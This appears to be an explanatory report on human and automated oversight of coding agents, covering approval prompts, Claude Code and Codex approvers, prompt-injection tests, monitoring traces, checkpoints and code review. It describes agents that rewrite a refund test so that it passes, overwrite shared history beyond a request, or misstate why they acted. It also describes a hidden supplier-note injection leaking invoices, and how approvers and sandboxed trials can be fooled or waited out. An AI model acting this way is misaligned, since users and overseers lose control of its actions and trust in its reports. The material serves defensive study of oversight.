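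Yan's experiment included such requests, and people distinguished between them to some extent. Among those who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport without being asked to, but only 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. But their answers were not very consistent. In the group that wrote its own rules, people approved 24 of the 56 prompts for actions they themselves had earlier said the assistant should never take.

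### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives the most direct evidence on whether people catch a dangerous command. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated approver blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

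| | Approver blocked | Approver allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the human and the approver to agree before a command could run would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the approver alone. Another 110 commands, about one in ten, got past both.

People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the approver's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been approving quickly from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the commands at random, which would help rule this out.

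The 13.6% is also hard to interpret because each person had only one trial. One tester in seven may read everything, or every tester may read about one prompt in seven. A company could address the first problem by picking good reviewers, but it would have to change the prompts or the workload to address the second.

The setting was artificial, and the commands were obviously dangerous from their text, which favours an approver that reads that text. The company that makes the approver also designed the comparison. These limitations make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but they can't easily explain a gap as large as 800 to 6.

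Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions for harm after its safety systems had flagged them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated approver. This evidence is weaker because Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so people who choose it may be doing more dangerous work.

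### Poor discrimination or a habit of saying yes

A reviewer can miss a dangerous command by failing to recognise it, or by being so used to approving that only an extreme case would produce a refusal. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. It needs two rates. H is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer rejects. F is the false alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that the reviewer also rejects. From these come two measures:

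- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, smaller shares become negative, and larger ones become positive. The first measure, d′, shows how well the reviewer tells harmful actions from harmless ones, where 0 is no better than chance. The second, c, is positive when the reviewer leans towards approval.

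Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of harmful commands (H = 0.136), but the company did not publish the share of harmless commands they rejected (F). If F were 0.03, for example, z(H) would be about −1.10 and z(F) about −1.88, so d′ would be about 0.78 and c about 1.49. Testers with these scores would be poor at telling harmful commands from harmless ones and would lean strongly towards approval.

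The assumed 3% matches the share of prompts that Claude Code's users reject, but those are other people answering other prompts. Different assumptions lead to very different conclusions from the same catch rate:

| Assumed F | d′ | c | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.09 | Fair discrimination, extreme reluctance to reject |
| 3% | 0.78 | 1.49 | Poor discrimination, strong reluctance |
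| 13.6% | 0 | 1.10 | No discrimination, rejections at random |

We therefore cannot tell from the published figures whether reviewers fail to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones or approve actions out of habit. Likewise, the fall from 17% to 5% may have happened because tired testers stopped understanding the commands, or because they understood them as well as before but became less willing to stop the work. Reviewers who cannot tell the difference need more informative prompts, while those who approve out of habit need fewer prompts. Any company that measures its reviewers should record how many harmless actions they reject as well as how many harmful ones they catch.

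### Prompts that describe consequences

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured both rates and varied what the prompt showed. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request doesn't show that the file contains what the user wanted to keep private.

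Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 volunteers per kind. The first prompt gave a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but combined them into one statement of the consequence, for example, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from the group totals.

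| Prompt | Unsafe requests rejected (H) | Safe requests rejected (F) | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Same facts as a consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

With more information, people became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and also more likely to reject requests overall. Most of the gain came from supplying the facts. Presenting them as a consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the adjusted estimate was uncertain, at 7.9 percentage points fewer (95% credible interval: 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more). When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the last two prompts did equally badly, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests under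 each.

People in Yan's study who were asked to approve every action also read plain descriptions instead of commands. They rejected 59.6% of the overreaching actions and 5.9% of the required ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.81 and a c of about 0.66. Neither study shows how people would do at work, because at least a third of the requests in each were unwanted, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. A developer may see hundreds of harmless requests for each harmful one.

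As a second illustration, suppose that 720 prompts, the number in OpenAI's snapshot, include seven harmful actions. An overseer with a 13.6% catch rate stops about one of the seven, and an approver with an 89% catch rate stops about six. At 89%, there is still a 56% chance that at least one harmful action gets through, if each catch is independent. If the overseer with the 13.6% catch rate also rejects 3% of the other 713 requests, it makes about 21 needless refusals for each useful one, and could come to treat refusing as a waste of time.

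Prompts need to be rare as well as informative, because better prompts would not make a workload of 720 reasonable. At the 33 seconds people took with the consequence statement, answering them all would take more than six and a half hours.

Developers can make approval requests rarer by letting the agent act first on changes that someone can undo. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user reviews which files changed rather than which commands ran. The system asks in advance only about actions nobody can reverse, such as reading a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Salerno and colleagues suggest a simpler change, stating in the approval prompt whether and how the user could undo the action.

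### How Claude Code's automated approver works

An automated approver removes most prompts by answering them itself. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

1. A separate check scans the files, web pages and command results that the agent takes in. If some text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the check adds a warning to it.
2. The harness lets some actions through without review. These include reading and searching files, anything the user's narrow permission rules allow, and edits to files inside the project.
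3. The approver reviews the rest, including most shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the results of tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions.
4. The approver first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reconsiders the same information with written reasoning and then decides.
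5. A blocked action returns to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the run ends.

These steps would not have protected the shop. The refund test is a file inside the project, so the agent could rewrite it to expect €18.00 without the approver reviewing the edit. Anthropic exempts such edits because people can review them later through the repository's history, which leaves the reviewer of the pull request to catch them. The script that reloads the test data would also run, because the developer had written a narrow rule to allow it.

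Anthropic tested an early version of the approver on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Because the last sample is so small, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might then overwrite the branch's shared history. The approver would treat the request as permission, although the user had never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried rewording the approver's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

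Anthropic later had outsiders attack the approver. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work, and the approver's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. Trajectory Labs then tried 72 attacks that used hidden instructions, ten times each. None succeeded against the latest Claude models with the approver switched on, but only 0.09% of attempts succeeded with it switched off, so the test is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the approver's effectiveness.

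### How Codex's automated approver differs

Codex uses its approver only when the agent asks to do something outside the sandbox. The approver, a separate Codex agent, receives the request in place of the user. Unlike Claude Code's approver, it also receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, and it can read files to fill in missing context, though it rarely does. It therefore has more evidence about what an action will do, but is also more exposed to misleading text. Anthropic tried adding the same material to its own approver and got worse results on overeager actions.

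After a refusal, the agent must find a substantially safer route or stop and ask the user. In OpenAI's snapshot, the approver refused seven of the 720 requests. The agent found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Codex also ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a refusal, but this allows only one more attempt at that exact action, and the approver reviews that attempt too.

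The table sets the two companies' measurements side by side. They come from different tests, so they cannot show which approver is better.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked | 0.4% of employees' tool calls | 0.9% of requests that employees had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| Attacks or leaks missed | 5.7% of artificial leaks | 0.7% of artificial attacks through hidden instructions |

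The 0.7% excludes attacks that delete or tamper with data. With those included, Codex's approver missed 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues think many of these cases were not serious enough to block. They also report that testers misled the approver into allowing harmful commands. The approver also doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could write an innocent-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

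### When the harm is not in the command

Like people, automated approvers that read only the conversation and the command can't see what the tool will do. Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so an approver that blocks both versions has not distinguished the harmful tool from the harmless one.

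With Claude Code's approval system, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When the researchers replaced it with their own system, Caper, the share fell to 6.9%. Caper runs the command in a sealed copy of the project and lists what changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. It then asks a model whether the user's request covers those effects, and restores the earlier state if the model refuses. Both tests used the same agent and the same approving model, neither of them Anthropic's, so the result concerns the design of the approval system and not the quality of Anthropic's approver.

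In the main version of Caper, the approver blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of dangerous tasks and interfered with 1.0% of their safe twins. This gives a d′, a measure of how well it distinguishes the two, of about 3.3. One existing safety model in the comparison blocked 8.8% of both the dangerous tasks and the safe twins, a d′ of zero. When a model predicted the effects from the command and the files it uses, harm fell as much as when the effects were observed, but the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins.

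This helps explain why Claude Code's approver caught 89% of the commands in Anthropic's experiment but let most of these tasks go wrong. Anthropic's commands were openly dangerous, unlike the ones in these tasks. In the shop's case, a trial run in a sealed environment would have shown the script trying to connect to the live database.

A trial run cannot undo an email or a payment, so the sealed copy must have no outside connections. Malicious code could also detect that it is in a trial and wait until the trial ends to act. Caper typically took only about three seconds per decision.

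### Whether this still counts as human oversight

Wang and colleagues argue that a model cannot replace the person, because a request such as "fix this bug" does not state everything the user would object to, and no model can recover a preference the user never expressed. An attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead the model that guards it. A user who allows access to one folder states a preference directly, whereas a model has to infer it. The misses that Anthropic examined support this argument, since most were wrong inferences about consent.

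Wang and colleagues also pointed out that none of the 21 products they examined in April 2026 trusted a model alone to decide what was safe. That argument is weaker now that Claude Code starts with an automated approver. But the popularity of automated approval does not settle whether a model alone should decide, given how little Michael and Roesner found users can see or control of such reviews. The title of OpenAI's account describes review "without synchronous human oversight", meaning without a person overseeing the agent at the time.

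The case for counting automated approval as human oversight starts with how little manual approval achieves. A person who approves 86% of openly dangerous commands is hardly overseeing anything. With an automated approver, people still choose the task, write the rules the approver applies and decide what to do when it keeps blocking actions. This could be enough under the theory that control requires a system to respond to people's reasons, whether or not someone is watching it. Article 14 would be harder to satisfy, because it requires "natural persons" to be able to oversee the system.

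The weak point is that both products involve the user after repeated blocks, when the approver is already stopping the agent. Allowing a harmful action is a more serious error, but neither product asks the user about it, however many times it happens. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent stopped to ask the user about three of 720 requests, while 713 went ahead. If one of the 713 was a mistake, the user would have to discover it some other way.

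An automated approver is therefore better described as a tool of human oversight than as a substitute for it, and only if someone sets its rules, samples the actions it allows and measures what it misses. Wang and colleagues accept that a model can filter out the clearly safe and clearly dangerous actions, leaving the rest to a person. Hossain and colleagues add that the system should send the person the cases where evidence is missing and identify what is missing. Neither product is built mainly around referring cases to a person in this way.

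Anthropic says its approver is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". But people seldom still review carefully by the fiftieth prompt. The shop could let the approver handle commands that affect only a branch, and prompt a developer only for the few that reach the live payment database. Each prompt should show the database's name, how many customer records would change, and whether a backup exists. A developer who sees one such prompt a week has a fair chance of reading it.

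## Watching the agent and interrupting it

Tired developers and automated approvers both let some harmful actions through. An overseer watching the agent work may still be able to stop it. To do so, the overseer has to follow the trace as it grows, notice when the agent departs from what was wanted, understand the departure, and act before the agent does harm.

Suppose the shop's developer is watching when the agent edits the shared rounding function. The edit is one line among dozens on the screen, and it looks like a sensible repair to anyone who has forgotten that card fees round up. A developer who remembers can interrupt the agent and explain. Interrupting a few minutes late does little harm, because the edit is on a branch. Watching is better suited to correcting a run like this one than to preventing sudden damage to live data.

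### Why people are poor at watching automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problem in industrial plants, where machines had taken over routine control and operators remained responsible for abnormal conditions. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot watch for unlikely faults.

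Taking over is also difficult because an operator needs a mental picture of what the process is doing and will do next, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must suddenly take over from a machine has to act on minimal information. A later summary, also called *Ironies of automation* (2020), raises the same concern about drivers expected to take control of a self-driving car in an emergency.

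Most coding agent runs are far shorter than half an hour, so the half-hour limit matters mainly for the rare long run, and perhaps for an afternoon of short runs that all go well. Unlike a quiet control panel, an agent's trace keeps filling with text, and the one important line looks much like the rest, so a developer is more likely to be overwhelmed than bored.

The difficulty of taking over applies more directly to software agents. A developer who checks on an agent after 20 minutes must work out what it has tried, what it has changed and what it is about to do, all while it keeps working. More reliable agents won't make this easier, because the developer will have had less practice at stepping in.

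### The signs developers rely on

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents, and most never chose to look at the agent's reasoning. Three instead relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run or conversation. One had noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent "starts doing random things".

Such signs take almost no attention to monitor, but they don't reveal quick mistakes. An agent that rewrites the refund test to expect €18.00 may finish sooner than one that repairs the code. A long run may also just mean that the test suite is slow.

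Agents' stated reasoning is also unreliable. One interviewee estimated that an agent was wrong about why it had done something 10% of the time, and said that it sounded confident even then. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of 115 respondents sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, and 67.0% said they checked the reasoning, logs or other records of the agent's steps. But of the 107 who answered the later questions, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped the reasoning or stopped reading early because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee felt that a user of AI became "more of a maintainer of AI" by following the reasoning closely.

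Two developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found correcting an agent mid-run inefficient and unreliable. One of them would stop the agent, rewrite the prompt and start again, because an agent given the right information still "doesn't get back on track". A likely reason is that the harness sends the model the whole conversation with every call, so the mistaken steps remain in the prompt beside the correction. Restarting removes those steps but also discards any good work.

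### Reading 7,230 words to check one answer

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, examined how people find mistakes in long traces. They used Magentic-One, a team of five agents that includes a planner, a programmer and a web browser. One task was to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. They gave the wrong answer; the correct one is Braintree and Honolulu.

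Six people with experience of language models each looked for errors in two failed runs, one on this question and one on a baseball statistic. They had 15 minutes per run and spent about ten of them reading before trying a change. The researchers had told them that the answer was wrong and what it should have been, whereas someone overseeing a live run would first have to notice that something was wrong.

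Eight other people then tried to steer one of the failed runs to the right answer. They had 30 minutes and a list of the errors the first group had found, but only two succeeded, so knowing the errors was evidently not enough to correct them. The success rate is out of date because the agents were much weaker than current ones, but long traces still take a long time to read.

The participants used AGDebugger, a tool that saves the agents' state before each message. A user can return to an earlier message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. Participants rated this feature 4.9 out of 5. It could spare users from choosing between redirecting and restarting, because it removes the mistaken steps and keeps the earlier work. But it cannot restore everything outside the agents. Epperson and colleagues note, for example, that it can return a browser to the same page but cannot undo changes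 to the website's own records.

### Do experienced users watch or look away?

A February 2026 study by Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users interrupted about 9% of the agent's turns, or stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users also approved fewer actions by hand. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

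Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy: new users check each action in advance, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The figures are evidence against simple neglect, because experienced users who had just stopped paying attention should have interrupted less often.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a less favorable view, pointing out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. That does not prove neglect, because most turns are short and many presumably need no correction. To determine whether users are neglecting oversight, researchers would need to know how many turns should have been interrupted.

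The averages combine sessions with and without manual approval, so they could also hide a lack of monitoring in the sessions where it matters most. For example, experienced users might never interrupt in the 40% of sessions where the agent needs no approval, but interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rate would be 0.6 × 15% = 9%, which matches the observed rate.

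Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and the default settings at the time steered new users towards approving each action. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day.

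People often interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching mistakes. According to the classification by Anthropic's model, they interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In another 7% they had already received enough help, and in a further 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves.

The figures make it likely that some experienced users watch the agent and intervene, but they don't show that this replaces the checks that users give up. A better test would insert faults into sessions without manual approval and record how many users interrupt the agent in time.

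Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) has newer data, covering sessions up to April 2026, but it measures who makes the decisions, not how often people approve or interrupt. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that much would take ten minutes, while the median turn lasts 45 seconds, although a turn with that much output probably lasts longer. Claude Code has since made an automated approver the default, so the February figures on automatic approval no longer describe a typical user's choice.

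The same analysis suggests that knowing the subject helps people rescue a run. Among sessions that hit trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of those with novices. The comparison is partly circular, because Anthropic's model rated expertise from the conversation, based partly on whether the user corrected the agent.

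### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also stop itself, which works even when nobody is watching. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting.

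Such questions are useful for gaps the agent detects. If the shop's agent finds two plausible ways to round a refund, it can ask which one the shop uses. But it won't ask whether a settings file points to the test database if it is wrongly certain that it does. Anthropic also cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### Where to place a checkpoint

A developer who cannot watch an agent continuously could check it at a few chosen moments. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a way to choose those moments. They first observed eight people using agents for tasks such as travel planning. The participants usually checked the final result, searched the history from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for the agent to redo the work from there.

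Checking only at the end is risky because small chances of error add up. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Checking after every step would catch each mistake early but take too much time.

The method estimates the total time for each possible position of the next checkpoint. This total always includes the time to check. If the work so far is right, the method adds the expected time for the rest of the task. If something is wrong, it adds the time to find the first mistake, correct it, redo the affected steps and finish the task, weighted by how likely the mistake is to have occurred at each step. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoint positions with the lowest expected total.

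The researchers tested this with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checkpoints during the task and once with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased the time by 4.5% when it came late. An early check saves time because it catches a mistake before the agent builds on it. When the mistake comes late, there is little work to redo even without checkpoints.

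The test favoured checkpoints because six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake. In a run without mistakes, a checkpoint only takes up time. The simulated agent got each step right between 87.5% and 93% of the time, depending on the task, and a more reliable agent would need fewer checks. Participants compared the calculated checkpoints only with a single check at the end, so the test did not establish whether they are better than a simple check halfway through.

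Two of the method's assumptions are a problem for oversight. The first is that people always recognise a mistake when they check, although they failed to do so in five of the 40 trials in the researchers' first study. The second is that only lost time matters, but a step that deletes customer records deserves a check even if it almost never goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions add mandatory checkpoints for such high-stakes actions.

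In the shop, the best early checkpoint would be after the agent finds the cause of the failing test but before it edits anything. The developer could then read one sentence, "The shared rounding function now always rounds up", and remember the reason for that change.

### Choosing one useful signal

A checkpoint helps only if the person can quickly tell whether the work is right. Passi and Singh argue that builders should aim for "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", meaning that the screen should show the few things that reveal a problem in time to act on it.

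Their example is a plot from the biology laboratory they observed. An agent had to label moments in a video of a walking fruit fly by whether a leg was on the ground or swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs over time. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines move together, something went wrong before the labelling, perhaps because the agent plotted the wrong points on the fly's body. The researcher can see this at a glance without reading any code.

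The plot cannot reveal every fault. Some programming languages number the first frame of a video 0 and others number it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong frame, but the two lines still alternate and the plot looks right. The laboratory's team also examines its agents' work after the run, so the example shows a good signal for live monitoring but does not test live monitoring itself.

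For the shop, a comparable signal would be the difference between what each test customer paid and got back, which should be zero for every full refund. An agent that rounds €17.991 up to €18.00 would produce a difference of one cent, even if it had rewritten the refund test to make every test pass. Detecting a refund sent to the wrong customer would need a separate check.

Choosing such a signal requires knowledge of the work. The biologist knew how flies walk, and the shop's developer knows that refunds must match payments. If a tool only displays every command, the overseer has to find the relevant evidence while the agent keeps running.

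### How many agents one person can supervise

Developers who run several agents at once have to divide their attention between them. Robotics researchers have studied the same problem and use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can control. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* defines neglect time as how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a set threshold. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore its performance.

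With NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time, the formula is:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If each agent works alone for NT minutes and then needs IT minutes of attention, one person can supervise NT / IT + 1 agents, because that is how many periods of attention fit into the full cycle of NT + IT minutes. For example, one person can supervise six agents that each work alone for 20 minutes and then need four minutes of attention. If each agent needs 15 minutes of attention instead, perhaps because its changes take that long to review, the person can supervise only about two.

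The table adds two more examples. One uses Claude Code's median turn of 45 seconds, and the other assumes the developer needs three minutes to recall each agent's task before dealing with it.

| Time the agent can be left alone | Attention it then needs | Fan-out | Whole agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 2 minutes | 1.4 | 1 |
| 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 2.3 | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 4 minutes, plus 3 to recall the task | 3.9 | 3 |
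| 20 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 | 6 |

These numbers are upper limits. The formula assumes that the agents are identical, work independently and need attention at evenly spaced times. It also assumes that the person does nothing else and loses no time switching between agents. Coding agents often break these assumptions. Two agents may edit the same rounding function, or three may need help at once, leaving two idle while the person helps the third. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) propose a model for robot teams that they found more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

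Neglect time is also easy to overestimate. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, distinguish it from activity time, the time a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command. An agent that can work for 45 minutes without asking anything has a long activity time, but if it might misread the task in the first five minutes, it may not be safe to ignore for the other 40. A developer who used 45 minutes as the neglect time in the formula would take on too many agents.

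Doubling the neglect time raises the fan-out as much as halving the interaction time. Starting from a neglect time of 20 minutes and an interaction time of four, either change allows 11 agents. But the longer neglect time also lets a mistake grow for up to 40 minutes before anyone looks. Shortening the interaction is safer if the overseer still catches as many faults, and a well-chosen signal could help with that. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) likewise treats the design of the interface, along with the robot's autonomy, as determining how many robots a person can manage.

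## Reviewing the code afterwards

A developer running several agents cannot watch them all and must leave much of the checking until a run has ended. Waiting does little harm while the changes are still on a branch, but the developer must then judge finished work, often hundreds of lines long, without having seen how the agent produced it.

### Ways to check a finished change

Most reviews start with the diff, a display of every line the agent added or deleted. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues first gets an overall picture, then reads the main features the agent touched, and leaves small corrections until last. Another looks at the name and inputs of each new function before submitting anything, and asks the agent whether any that seem odd are needed.

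The developer can also run the program. In the shop, that means running the test suite and then buying and returning something in a test copy of the site. Trying it by hand can reveal problems nobody wrote a test for, such as a confirmation email with the wrong amount.

For large changes, one interviewee has the agent follow every function call and draw a diagram of how data moves through the pull request. Such a diagram might show that the new returns page never calls the refund function, but not that the function computes the wrong amount. The agent may also draw the diagram incorrectly. Passi and Singh argue that builders should design proper records for reviewers instead of leaving the agent to explain itself.

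Developers can also ask a second agent to review the change. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Codex trained to review code, which can search the whole repository and run code. It comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. The figure is 53% for its comments on pull requests written by people.

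A review with no comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI tuned the reviewer to leave out doubtful findings. Trębacz and colleagues want each comment to be worth the reader's time, which they express roughly as:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a bug would waste an hour of the shop's time, checking the comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another five. Reporting a finding with a 20% chance of being right would then save an average of 0.2 × 60 − 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2 minutes, so the reviewer should omit it. The developer sees a clean review of a change that has a one-in-five chance of containing that bug.

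The agent that writes the code and the agent that reviews it use the same underlying model, so both may misread a request in the same way. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Production code and prototypes

How much developers review the code depends largely on what it is for. The interviewee who approved every line of production code did so because colleagues' decisions in meetings depended on knowing exactly how it worked. Another reviewed agents' changes to existing software more strictly than changes made by people. In a large, old codebase, many parts depend on each other, so a small edit can break a distant part of the code.

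One interviewee let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. This is reasonable when the worst outcome is an embarrassing demonstration, but not if the prototype becomes the product. For example, if someone connects the shop's demonstration returns page to live payments, code that nobody has read will handle real money. The team should then review the page as if the agent had just submitted it.

### Understanding code that somebody else wrote

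Agents' code is hard to review partly because the reviewer did not write it. One interviewee spent "quite a bit of time" working out the code when they wanted to change something as small as a font size. Another compared reading an agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, measured this loss of understanding in an experiment. They had 54 computer science students build a tic-tac-toe variant for the web with one of two randomly assigned assistants based on GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the students' files. The other was a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the extracts in the questions. After that, they added features to the game with help from only the chatbot.

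The students who used the agent built the game faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They did not do much better than the other group at adding features, although they started from better code. After adjusting for how well each student had done on the first task, Balepur and colleagues found that those who used the agent did worse.

Students who reviewed the agent's changes more actively tended to understand the code better. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who let their next prompt accept the changes automatically averaged 62%. These groups were small, and the first had also known more about web programming beforehand. Even the first group averaged less than the students who used the chatbot, so reviewing may be a poor substitute for writing as a way to understand code.

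The participants were students building a toy game, and they did not know they would be asked questions afterwards. A professional who expects to maintain the code for years might read it more closely. In an exploratory analysis, the students understood the code better when it was shorter and had fewer comments, and a developer can easily ask an agent to write code that way.

### Reviewing again after every correction

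When a reviewer asks the agent to fix a fault, the agent may change other things too. Two of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed therefore felt they had to review everything again after each correction.

Larger datasets also show repeated review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. When a reviewer's comment instructs an agent, it can produce another version to check. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), such instructions made up 26% of people's review comments on agents' pull requests, compared with 2% on pull requests written by people.

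A tool can reduce this work by showing what has changed since the developer's last review. Suppose a pull request has 400 lines and needs three corrections. Reading all of it at first and again after each correction means reading 1,600 lines. If each correction changes 20 lines, rereading only the changed lines reduces the total to 460. A new line can still change what an old one does, so the developer should also rerun the whole test suite, though weak tests may miss such effects.

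### Taking passing tests as proof

Besides treating the plan as a record of the work, developers in the interviews used three shortcuts. They relied on test results, skimmed the code, or trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. Test results are attractive because they are quick to read and the checking is automatic. One developer argued that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests.

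The following invented function calculates refunds for the shop:

```python
def refund(order):
    price = current_price(order.item)
    return round(price * (1 - order.discount), 2)
```

In the test, a customer buys a €19.99 item at a 10% discount and returns it immediately, and the refund should be €17.99. The function passes, but it calculates the refund from the item's price at the time of the return, not the price at the time of sale. If the price rises to €24.99 before the customer returns the item, the refund is €22.49 and the shop loses €4.50. If the price falls to €14.99, the customer loses €4.50.

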